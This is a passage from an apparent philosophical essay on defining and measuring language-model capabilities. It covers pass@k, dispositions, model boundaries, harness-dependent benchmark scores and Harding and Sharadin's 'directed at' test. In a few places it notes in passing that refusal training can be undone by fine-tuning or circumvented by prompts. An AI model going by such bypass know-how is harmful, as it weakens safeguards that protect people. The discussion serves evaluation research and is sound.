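With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 1,000, this probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A machine that picks numbers at random from 000 to 999 has the same chance of producing the right three-digit answer at least once in a thousand attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
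| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Random five-token answer | About 3 in 10²⁴ | About 3 in 10²³ | About 3 in 10²² | About 3 in 10²¹ |

The random-token machine would also reach 63 per cent, but only after about ten billion years at a million answers per second. The modal analysis treats every row of the table alike, because success is possible in all of them. Jaster's account distinguishes the rows by their success rate per attempt, which doesn't change with the number of attempts.

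### What pass@k measures

Researchers who test code-writing models often report a measure called pass@k. For a single problem, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* answers from the model is correct, which usually means the code passes a set of tests. For a benchmark, it is the average of those chances over all the problems. Pass@1 is the average success rate per attempt.

Testers could estimate pass@k by taking *k* answers to each problem and checking whether any is correct, but the result would depend heavily on luck. They usually take a larger number of answers, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. The estimate for that problem is then:

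*1 − (n − c choose k) ÷ (n choose k)*

Here "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* answers out of *n*. The fraction is the proportion of those selections that contain no correct answer, so subtracting it from 1 gives the proportion that contain at least one. Suppose a model gives ten answers and one is correct. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 126 of them leave out the correct answer. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 50 per cent.

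Putting the observed success rate, *c/n*, into the formula for repeated attempts is simpler but gives too low a figure on average. Suppose a model is right half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75 per cent. If testers take two answers, they will see no correct answers a quarter of the time, one correct answer half the time and two a quarter of the time. The simpler method gives estimates of 0, 75 and 100 per cent in those cases, for a weighted average of 62.5 per cent. The method that counts selections gives 0, 100 and 100 per cent, for a weighted average of 75 per cent.

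Pass@k rises with *k* whenever a model's chance of success on each independent attempt is between 0 and 1. The random three-digit machine's chance of at least one success rises from 0.1 per cent with one attempt to 63 per cent with a thousand, although the machine hasn't changed. The rise alone therefore can't show that a model has an ability hidden at pass@1.

If the answers are three-digit numbers, random guessing will solve about 63 per cent of problems at least once when each is attempted a thousand times. But if a model produces a correct five-token answer even once in a thousand attempts, it is almost certainly not choosing tokens at random. A single success can thus be strong evidence that something in the model favours the right answer, even if the model is far too unreliable for us to say that it can solve the problem. However, a model can easily do better than random tokens just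 by writing fluent English, or because it has learned that the answers to such problems tend to be small numbers. It is more informative to compare the model with one that has those general skills but can't solve the problem.

Pass@k can also distinguish between models with the same pass@1. If one model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest, and another has an even chance of solving any problem on each attempt, both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. With ten attempts per problem, the first still scores 50 per cent, but the second scores 99.9 per cent because it can solve every problem some of the time.

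If one model has a higher pass@k than another at the same *k*, this may only mean that its guesses are more varied. Suppose every question has ten possible answers. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question, and is right on 60 per cent of questions, scores 60 per cent however many attempts it gets. A model that picks answers at random scores 10 per cent with one attempt but 65 per cent with ten, even though its answers have nothing to do with the questions. Cases where one model leads at pass@1 and another at a large *k* are part of the evidence in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, teaches it anything new.

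A high pass@k is most useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer. In the notation, C then includes *k* attempts and some way of checking them. A programmer can run each piece of code against tests, and an attacker who needs only one working method of breaking into a computer can try a thousand on a copy of it. Maisy could find the combination to her safe the same way, since the door opens only for the right one, though at ten seconds per attempt this could take about 3,000 years. A patient who receives a thousand different diagnoses, one of them correct, is no better off unless someone can tell which is correct.

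## What carries the ability and where the system ends

An expert's bullseye can look the same as a beginner's, but the expert is more likely to hit another because the basis of her ability lasts from one throw to the next. Physicists can describe the basis of a window's fragility in some detail. Strong bonds hold the atoms of glass in a rigid network, so the atoms can't slide past one another as they do in copper. When a blow bends the pane, the strain concentrates at the tip of a tiny scratch. The bonds there snap one after another, and the crack runs across the pane.

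The weights are the basis of a language model's abilities, because they account for the answers it tends to give. Anyone who has the file can look up every weight exactly and still not know whether the model can add or write Welsh. People mostly find that out by running it.

### Whether a disposition is the same thing as its basis

In 1982, the philosophers Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that every disposition must have a causal basis. By this they meant a property of the thing, or a set of its properties, that is enough to cause the manifestation when the trigger comes. One can set out the argument for a glass as follows:

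1. If someone struck this fragile glass, it would break.
2. The blow alone would not be enough, since the same blow leaves a steel cup whole.
3. So some property of the glass would combine with the blow to cause the breaking.

If breaking is partly a matter of chance, the basis is whatever gives the glass its particular chance of breaking. Without such a property, the breaking would have nothing to do with the glass, and we would have no reason to call the glass fragile.

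They also argued that the basis and the disposition are different properties. A wine glass is fragile because of its bonds, and a dry biscuit is fragile because of its air pockets. If fragility were the same property as both of these bases, the bonds and the air pockets would be the same property, which they are not.

One reply is that "fragility" could refer to one property in glass and another in biscuits, just as "the capital" refers to Paris in France and Rome in Italy. But glass and biscuits still seem to have something in common that makes the word true of both. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson thought they share the property of having some basis or other that leads to breaking. Similarly, two AI models that began training from different random numbers will have different weights, yet both may be able to add, so being able to add can't be the same thing as having one particular set of weights.

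If the bonds and the blow are enough to break the glass, and fragility is something other than the bonds, then fragility plays no part in breaking it, which is awkward for a realist. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson accepted this result. Śāntarakṣita had faced a similar choice about fire, and avoided a power that does nothing by saying that the power is the fire itself.

Mumford's answer in *Dispositions* is closer to Śāntarakṣita's. He holds that the glass has a single state, which we can describe by what it does ("fragile") or by its structure (the bonds). Each object's fragility is its own structure, bonding in the glass and air pockets in the biscuit, so it doesn't follow that bonding in general is the same as air pockets. Fragility also has a causal role, because it is the state that makes the glass break. The drawback is that the glass and the biscuit share only a description, which a reductionist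 would happily accept.

Alexander Bird's *Nature's Metaphysics* (2007) defends a stronger realism about the most basic properties in physics. Electrons repel one another, but physicists know of no inner structure in an electron that would explain why. Bird holds that charge is by its nature a power to produce effects like this repulsion, with no further property underneath. At least one disposition, charge, would then be its own basis rather than something distinct from it.

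Critics object that if every basic property is only a power to affect other properties, none of them has a definite character, because each is defined only by its relations to the others. Bird replied that a pattern of relations can be enough to tell its members apart. On a railway map with no names, for example, a traveller can still identify each station if no two have the same place in the network. Even if Bird is right about basic physical properties, that gives little reason to think that larger things have powers without a basis, and a model's ability to add still depends on its weights.

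### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it contains a "dormitive virtue", and they applaud him. The joke is that he has only said opium makes people sleep because it has the power to do so, and critics of powers have repeated it ever since.

The reply is useless to someone who wants to know how opium works. A chemist can explain that opium contains morphine, which attaches to receptors on nerve cells and alters the signals between them. But "because opium makes people sleep" is informative if the question is why a particular patient fell asleep at four in the afternoon. He might have been exhausted, or he might have taken the opium in a large glass of wine. The reply implies that he would probably fall asleep tomorrow if he were well rested and took the same dose in water, which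 may be false.

Citing a power is therefore informative when something else might have produced the event and the claim commits the speaker to predictions about other cases. "The model got the answer right because it can multiply" doesn't explain how the model multiplies. But if someone suspects that the model had seen the answer in training or had used a calculator, she learns from it that the speaker thinks otherwise. She can check by turning off the calculator and choosing two long numbers that nobody is likely to have multiplied before. She couldn't check a spoon-bender's claim this way if he blamed every failure on a sceptic.

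### The key and the lock

If the basis of an ability is inside its bearer, an exact copy of the bearer should have the same ability. Philosophers call a property intrinsic if exact copies always share it, and extrinsic if they may differ in it because of their surroundings. Lewis took fragility to be intrinsic when he discussed the sorcerer's glass. Keys are a well-known problem for the idea that all dispositions are intrinsic.

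In 1666, the chemist Robert Boyle used the example of a lock and key to argue against philosophers who treated each quality of a body as a separate entity inside it. The first lock was only a piece of iron in a certain shape, and the first key was only another. Once both existed, each had a new capacity, since the key could turn the lock and the lock could be opened with the key. Boyle insisted that nothing had been added to either piece of iron.

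Sydney Shoemaker made the example more precise in 1980. A key on his key ring can open locks of a certain design, and it can also open his front door. It would lose the first power only if it changed, for instance if someone filed it down, but it could lose the second without changing, if a locksmith fitted a different lock to the door. Shoemaker counted only the first power as intrinsic.

Many philosophers conclude that the key's only real disposition is the power to open locks of that design, and that "this key can open the front door" merely adds a fact about the door. McKitrick argued in 2003 that both are dispositions. The power to open the front door has a manifestation and a trigger, and it satisfies the usual conditional that if someone turned the key in that door, the door would open. Another of her examples is a suitcase's weight, understood as its disposition to push down a scale,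 which is smaller on the moon. Similarly, water may be disposed to dissolve the contents of her pocket when it holds sugar lumps, but it loses that disposition when she replaces them with coins.

Vulnerability is probably her best case. Suppose a city builds a wall that keeps out every army. Someone who thinks all dispositions are intrinsic could say that the wall is outside the city and only masks its vulnerability. But then no city could become less vulnerable by acquiring outside defences, which isn't how people use the word. They could instead count the wall as part of the city, so that building it changes the city itself. Whether the city's loss of vulnerability is an intrinsic change therefore depends on where the city ends.

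The dispute is partly about which properties should be called "dispositions", and both claims about the key can be true either way. We can tell which kind of claim we are making by imagining a copy of the bearer somewhere else. A copy of Shoemaker's key in another country can open locks of the same design, but it can open his front door only if somebody brings it there and he hasn't changed the lock.

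### Narrow and wide abilities

Vihvelin draws a similar distinction for people. Someone has the narrow ability to do something if she has the necessary skills and is in the physical and psychological condition to use them. She has the wide ability if she also has the means and the opportunity, and nothing outside her is in the way. The tennis player on the train has only the narrow ability to serve. If she breaks her arm, she loses that too, even though she still has her skills.

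Kittle describes a narrow ability as roughly what other philosophers call a general ability. He says that people seem to have such abilities because of their intrinsic properties, but warns that this is not straightforward. For example, a person has abilities only while she is alive, so having any ability implies that her surroundings can support life.

An ability can also be intrinsic even if describing it requires mentioning the surroundings. Vihvelin points out that someone who says "I can play tennis" means on a proper court in decent weather, not on the moon or in a sandstorm. The court is part of the description of her ability (C, in the notation *x can do A, given C*), but the skill is in her. Likewise, "can open locks of this design" mentions locks but describes the shape of a key. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses only its wide ability and keeps something like a narrow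 one.

To apply this distinction, we need to know where the bearer of the ability ends. This is easy to tell for a key, hard for the patient who writes using a wand and a sensitive keyboard, and harder still for software.

### Where a language model ends

When someone sends a question to a language model, the weights are only part of what produces the answer. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The model then uses its weights to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling method picks one token, by taking the most probable or drawing at random according to the probabilities. Software called the harness surrounds these steps, and a commercial product may also add hidden instructions and filters.

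The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin count only the weights and the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, as the model. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. Developers train the weights with one particular tokenizer, but the text can be split differently without changing the model, and researchers have improved a model's score on a set of abstract puzzles this way. Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention. They propose treating a part of the surrounding software as belonging to the model if all evaluations of the model hold that part fixed.

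| Part of the system | Do testers vary it? | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Not usually, if they want to test the same model | Model |
| Tokenizer | Occasionally | Conditions |
| Sampling method | Often | Conditions |
| Memory between steps | Often | Conditions |
| Tools | Often | Conditions |
| Hidden instructions and filters | The developer can, but outsiders often can't | Depends on whose tests count |

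The rule fits most of what testers do. A practical consequence is that a tester who has never varied some part of the system can't tell how much of the result is due to that part. The last row shows a weakness in the rule. An outsider who can reach a model only through a company's website always tests it with the company's filters in place, so under the rule the filters are part of the model for her, but not for the developer, who can switch them off. The two may then disagree about whether "the model" can give instructions for making a weapon, because she means the model with its filters and the developer means the model without them.

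The boundary can also move without any change to the system. If every tester uses the same tokenizer for years, the rule makes it part of the model. It stops being part of the model as soon as one researcher tries another, much as Shoemaker's key loses the power to open a door when a locksmith changes the lock. Harding and Sharadin can accept this, since they are choosing a convention. But a convention about testing can't determine which part of the system is the basis of an ability.

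Fine-tuning causes more trouble because testers sometimes use it to find out what a model can do, and it changes the weights. If these tests count as evaluations of the original model, even the weights don't stay fixed across its evaluations. Excluding the tests means treating the fine-tuned model as a different model, which requires already knowing what makes something the same model. The rule therefore works best for software around the weights, once we have agreed that the weights are part of the model.

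Harding and Sharadin also infer from their rule that very complex scaffolding, such as software that links many calls to a model, creates a new model. It may be sensible to treat such a system as a new bearer of the ability, but it's hard to see how this follows from the rule. Testers can vary complex scaffolding as easily as simple scaffolding, and when they do, the rule counts it as part of the conditions.

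### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other.

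The two harnesses differed mainly in what Astra had available from its earlier moves. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form the testers can't read, and to condense conversations that grow too long. The two best scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer.

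| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, so the differences within the right-hand column probably mean little. The differences between the columns are far too large to dismiss as chance variation. The adapter's better results also cost less, at about $17,000 for the maximum-effort run compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

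OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). By OpenAI's account, the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support its main point.

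According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's results by saying that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. A shared interface stops companies from competing over who can build the best harness, but it can suit some models better than others. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing that reasoning may put them at a particular disadvantage. Similarly, everyone at a memory competition works in silence, which suits people who memorise without music but causes Margot to fail.

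The ability can belong to Astra's weights or to the whole assembled system, and both readings are consistent. If it belongs to the weights, both scores describe the same weights under different conditions. The weights did not change between the runs, so their narrow ability did not change either, and the adapter added something closer to means and opportunity. If it belongs to the whole system, the runs tested two different systems, each with its own score. No score describes the weights alone, because weights can't make a move in a game without surrounding software. The 62.7 per cent is therefore the score of Astra with a plain interface and its own notes, and the 99.9 per cent is the score of Astra with OpenAI's system for managing its context.

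Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, the harness is one of the conditions, because ARC Prize varied it. But a customer who always runs Astra with OpenAI's settings holds them fixed, so for her it is natural to attribute the ability to the assembled system. The higher score is a better guide to what she can expect, at least for tasks that resemble the games.

Switching bearers partway through a comparison is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent. However, the article's title gives the model too little credit. The adapter contains no strategies for the games, and Astra produced the material it carries from one move to the next.

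A harness can contribute much more than that. In an earlier test reported by The Decoder, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had presumably supplied much of what the model needed for the familiar game. This suggests asking whether each part supplies a solution, like a friend whispering answers to a student, or only lets the model use what it has worked out, like a sheet of scrap paper. The rule about fixed parts doesn't consider this difference.

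It is harder to decide whether tools are part of the system. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. In one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline could not run code. That description is right for comparing Astra with people, but Astra wrote the programs during the test, so the solutions in them came from the model, even though it needed a computer to run them.

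Other models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. How much these scores improve on Astra's depends on the harness used, since 97.46 per cent is far above one of Astra's best scores and slightly below the other.

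## A definition of capability for language models

Astra's two scores suggest a simple rule, which is to find the conditions that suit a model best and credit it with whatever it reliably does there. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, suggest that people in machine learning already work with this idea. In the notation *x can do A, given C*, the rule is:

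*x can do A if and only if there is some C in which x reliably does A.*

They call this the orthodox account because it is a version of the modal analysis that Lewis and Kratzer gave. They reject it because a model can reliably give right answers while doing something other than the task. Their own definition adds a version of the condition "if it tried" that can apply to a system without intentions.

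Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A tester could find out by giving him vases with known histories and comparing his verdicts with the records. If she uses Yuan dynasty vases instead, she learns about his ability to spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. For a model that might be able to add, a question could be the pair 23 and 34, and success would be the output 57. The tester also needs a prompting strategy, a rule for turning each pair into text such as "What is 23 + 34?" The prompting strategy is part of C, like the lighting in the room where Kevin examines the vases.

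### Luck, bad light and memorised answers

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for an account of ability. The account must treat reliable success as better evidence of ability than a single success, since Kevin may get lucky with one vase. It must also separate competence, which is having the ability, from performance, which is what happens on an occasion. Kevin keeps his ability to spot forgeries even when he is distracted or the light is poor. Finally, the account must not count coincidental successes.

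The orthodox account meets the requirements about reliability and competence, because it demands repeated success but allows a model to fail with one prompt and succeed with another. It has trouble ruling out coincidental success. Suppose Kevin gets every vase right because he has seen them all before and remembers the labels, or because he picks out the most worn vases and those happen to be the forgeries. He succeeds reliably in both cases, but he could misjudge a new vase.

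If a user tells a model "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer by following the instruction. If the user tells it to answer everything with a random number between 50 and 60, it may also produce 57. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add.

Harding and Sharadin also give real cases. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, relied largely on three shortcuts to do well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. One shortcut was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT did worse. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, so its success on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

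A shortcut doesn't always rule out an ability. If Kevin had a shortcut that worked on every vase, Harding and Sharadin would say that he can detect forgeries by using it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds that BERT's failures on some datasets matter much more if the question is whether BERT understands language in general. So a success is a coincidence only relative to a particular A, when the method behind it would fail on other cases A covers.

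### The stand-in for trying

Harding and Sharadin propose this definition, put here in the same notation:

*x can do A if and only if there is some set of background conditions C in which, across the questions that test for A, the following reliably holds: if the best explanation of x's output is that it is directed at doing A, then x succeeds in doing A.*

The clause about the best explanation replaces "if x tried" in the simple conditional account. We ask what end best explains the output, which doesn't require the model to want or intend anything. We judge each explanation by what it predicts about other cases. If a model wrote 57 because it was adding, it should write 58 when the user changes 23 to 24. If it was following an instruction to write 57, it should still write 57 after that change.

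An output can be directed at a task and still be wrong. A model that answers 52 to 28 + 34 has probably added the digits without carrying the ten, which explains the mistake better than random guessing does.

Harding and Sharadin turn the idea into a behavioural test. An output counts as directed at A if it changes when the tester alters the prompt in a way that is relevant to A, and stays the same when the alteration is irrelevant. For addition, changing 23 to 24 is relevant, while rewriting "23 + 34" as "the sum of 23 and 34" is irrelevant.

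| What produces the answer 57 | After changing 23 to 24 | After rewording the sum | Directed at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 23 and 34 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Following "Whatever I ask, output 57" | 57 | 57 | No |
| Picking a random number between 50 and 60 | Probably another number | Probably another number | No |

The tester can check the rival explanations in the same way. If she thinks the model is following the instruction to output 57, she can change the number in the instruction and see whether the model outputs the new number.

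### The protocol with invented numbers

The definition leads to a protocol for testing a model:

1. Decide what counts as doing A, and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Put every question to the model and record its output.
4. Discard the outputs that are not directed at A, using a test chosen in advance.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do A. If there is no such set, conclude that it can't.

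Suppose a tester asks a model 200 addition questions under one set of conditions. She discards 40 outputs because the model refused, changed the subject or repeated a number from the instructions. Of the remaining 160 answers, 152 are correct, so the model succeeds on 95 per cent of the questions it "tries". If all 40 discarded outputs were wrong, its raw score is 152/200, or 76 per cent. Someone who requires 90 per cent for this ability would credit the model with it based on the first figure but not the second.

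Discarding outputs can also lower a score. If the model had memorised the answers to 100 of the questions and got only 30 of the others right, its raw score would be 65 per cent. After the tester discarded the memorised answers, its score would be 30 per cent.

A negative verdict at step 5 is less certain than a positive one, because the model might have succeeded under conditions the tester didn't try.

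The behavioural test can also discard genuine attempts. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, cite a large body of evidence that models' answers shift with superficial changes in wording and format. Suppose a model gets a sum right 80 per cent of the time, independently for each wording, and never gives the same wrong answer twice. If the tester asks each question in three wordings and keeps it only if all three answers agree, she keeps about 51 per cent of the questions. The model scores 100 per cent on these, because answers that agree are always correct. A model that is right only 30 per cent of the time would also score 100 per cent, but on about 3 per cent of the questions.

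She could avoid this by looking for the best explanation of all the outputs together. If most of the wrong answers are exactly ten too low, the model is probably adding and failing to carry, even if it makes the mistake with one wording and not another. This fits the definition, and Harding and Sharadin say their behavioural test is only one way to apply it.

### When the model almost never tries

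Suppose the model refuses 196 of the 200 questions and answers the other four correctly. The protocol gives it 100 per cent, but a model that is right half the time would answer all four correctly about 6 per cent of the time. The four questions may also have been the easiest. Harding and Sharadin concede that the evidence weakens as the tester discards more outputs, and warn against claiming that a model has an ability when it tries to answer only a narrow range of questions. For such cases, they suggest examining the model's internal states.

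Developers often train models to refuse some requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust the weights using people's preferences between outputs, partly so that the model won't produce things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often a model tries to do something, not how well it does when it tries. Their evidence is that a little further training undoes the effect and suitable prompts get around it.

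In the invented example, the model's raw score is 76 per cent because it tries on 80 per cent of questions and succeeds on 95 per cent of those. Another model could get the same raw score by always trying and succeeding 76 per cent of the time. The two models may need different help. According to Harding and Sharadin, putting a few solved examples in the prompt can get a model to try the right task, while getting it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

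Some researchers now measure such tendencies separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests of risk aversion and of ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one doesn't know about. Among models with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how the mathematics of tendencies differs from that of capabilities. Capability is usually represented by giving each task one level of difficulty, with success more likely as ability increases. For a tendency, each task has a lower and an upper limit, so a model can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

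The hardest case for the definition is a model trained so that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. Harding and Sharadin say that we would want to call the ability gone, even though it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. Lehrer's red candy example raises the same problem. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that the conditional about the model has a definite truth value, because they mean so little by "trying".

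They could borrow the repair that Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan proposed, which requires some suitable action to be practically available, and they suggest measuring availability for a language model by the total probability of the outputs that would count as the action. This is an improvement on the human case, where "available" sounded like another word for having the ability. But someone still has to decide how small the probability must be before the action counts as unavailable. Anyone worried about an attacker who can send a million requests should set the limit very low.

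### Which background conditions count

The definition requires only one suitable set of conditions, but papers that adopt it don't always keep that detail. *Just aware enough* (2026) paraphrases it with "appropriate conditions", and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as reliable success if the system "tried", without mentioning conditions. Adding "appropriate" is natural, because a prompt can contain the answer, but then we need to know which conditions are appropriate.

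Harding and Sharadin exclude unsuitable prompts with the clause about trying. If the prompt reads "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?", a model that copies the answer will still write 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24, so she will discard the output.

This works only if the tester edits the finished prompt. Harding and Sharadin count any rule that turns questions into text as a prompting strategy, so the rule could calculate the sum and insert it in the prompt. If she instead changes the question and runs the rule again, the new prompt will contain 58, and the model will copy it. The model will seem to respond to the numbers, although the rule did the addition.

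Editing the prompt doesn't catch every case either. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a long prompt could list the sum of each. A model that looks up its answers there will give new answers when the numbers change and the same answers when only the wording changes, so it passes the test. By the reasoning about Kevin's perfect shortcut, it can add two-digit numbers given the list. This seems acceptable as long as the claim mentions the list, just as Kittle's mediocre tennis player can beat a champion given that the champion is anaesthetised.

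Removing the list won't necessarily show what it contributed. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) similarly argues that a model that fails without its memory may have lost a condition for using a capacity, so the failure alone doesn't show that the memory exercised the capacity. Putting some errors in the list would be more informative. If the model repeats them, it is probably looking up its answers, and if it gives the correct sums instead, it is probably adding.

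The purpose of a test can narrow the conditions further. People who use a chatbot on a website can usually change only the prompt, so Harding and Sharadin hold the other conditions fixed when they ask what it can do there. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability and lack only a "deployment-specific" one. To compare models fairly, Harding and Sharadin would give each model the conditions that suit it best, whereas ARC Prize does the opposite with its Standard harness.

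### Whether behaviour can settle what an output is directed at

Harding and Sharadin accept that their test has limits. It can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. They think understanding a language and being sensitive to which words occur together may be such a pair. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the tester can make few, if any, irrelevant changes. It is also unclear how much the tester must reword a question to be sure the model isn't repeating a memorised answer.

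*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the fact that very different systems can produce the same outputs. It treats success as only part of the evidence for human-like cognitive competence, and proposes building systems without cognition that produce the same results. This objection is serious if A is understanding or reasoning in the way people do, but it matters much less if A is getting sums right, since a pocket calculator can do that without resembling a person.

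Testers can also look beyond the final answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that can't answer in the required format may still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to different answers. Harding and Sharadin add that researchers may have to examine the calculations inside a model and intervene on them. If a researcher found the part of a model that carries the ten, and disabling it stopped the model from carrying, she would have good evidence that the model's answers came from adding. Failing to find such a part would be weaker evidence that the model wasn't adding, because it might add by a method she didn't know to look for.

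### Rival definitions

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability more simply, as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. A tester who uses this definition doesn't have to search for the best conditions or decide what an output is directed at. But she would have to say that a model that memorised the test has the capability. She also couldn't say that a badly designed protocol had missed an ability, only that another protocol gave a different result.

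Other researchers define capability through a statistical model of test results. Jo and Wilson describe five such theories, all of which come from the testing of people:

- Capability is the average score, apart from random error.
- It is a latent trait, in the statistical sense of a quantity inferred from scores, with allowance for how difficult each question is.
- It is a set of skills that the test-taker has or hasn't mastered. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction.
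- It is a network of skills, some of which depend on others.
- It includes speed or effort as well as correct answers.

The choice of method affects how much ability a model is judged to have. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each question. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, but the latent-trait method gave it a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions. The skill-based methods also gave different estimates of social reasoning. When the network accounted for missing world knowledge, it attributed some of the models' mistakes to that and produced higher estimates of their social reasoning.

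The theory of separate skills deals with coincidence differently from Harding and Sharadin. It gives each question one probability that someone without the skills will guess the answer, and another that someone with them will slip. This handles luck well without anyone having to decide whether a particular answer was a guess. It handles memorisation less well, because a model can give a memorised answer every time. Jo and Wilson themselves stress that models' errors are often systematic, which breaks an assumption these theories share.

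ADeLe, a system described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, rates each task's demands on 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. A model's results on many tasks give a profile of its abilities. The profile helps predict how the model will perform on new tasks, which the behavioural test was not designed to do. But if the model had memorised some of the answers, the profile could wrongly indicate that it had reasoned its way to them.

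Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is best. They ask testers to fill in an "evaluation card" stating what a higher score means and which factors they averaged over or held fixed. In their study, they varied the wording but kept the sampling settings the same, and they didn't let the models reason at length or choose the best of several answers. A model that did badly in that study might still have the ability under Harding and Sharadin's definition, if it would succeed when allowed to reason at length.

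## What a test score shows about an ability

A model that fails a test may pass when it can reason at greater length, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Noam Chomsky gave linguists terms for this in 1965, when he distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, which is how she uses it on a particular occasion, when she may be tired, distracted or short of memory.

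Native speakers of English sometimes say "swimmed", though they know that the past tense is "swam". Most of them also lose track of "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked". The sentence only repeats a construction they handle easily in "The cat that the boy fed purred", so the difficulty is probably keeping three unfinished clauses in mind at once. Those who have never learned Mandarin also fail to understand it, but a better memory wouldn't help them, because they don't know the language.

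Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish between performance and competence in machines, as psychologists already do in infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, infants stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to have expected the floating object to fall, so they may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

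Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't start speaking, but this could be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar for combining them. His failure is better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn a human language than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because signing doesn't require a vocal tract.

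### Comparing people with machines

Some image-recognition networks confidently label certain patterns of stripes and noise as a crossword puzzle, although people don't see one. The networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can describe the stripes. Firestone reports that when he and Zhou made people choose among labels from that list, their choices agreed with the networks' more often than they would have by chance. At least part of the difference therefore came from how people and networks were allowed to answer.

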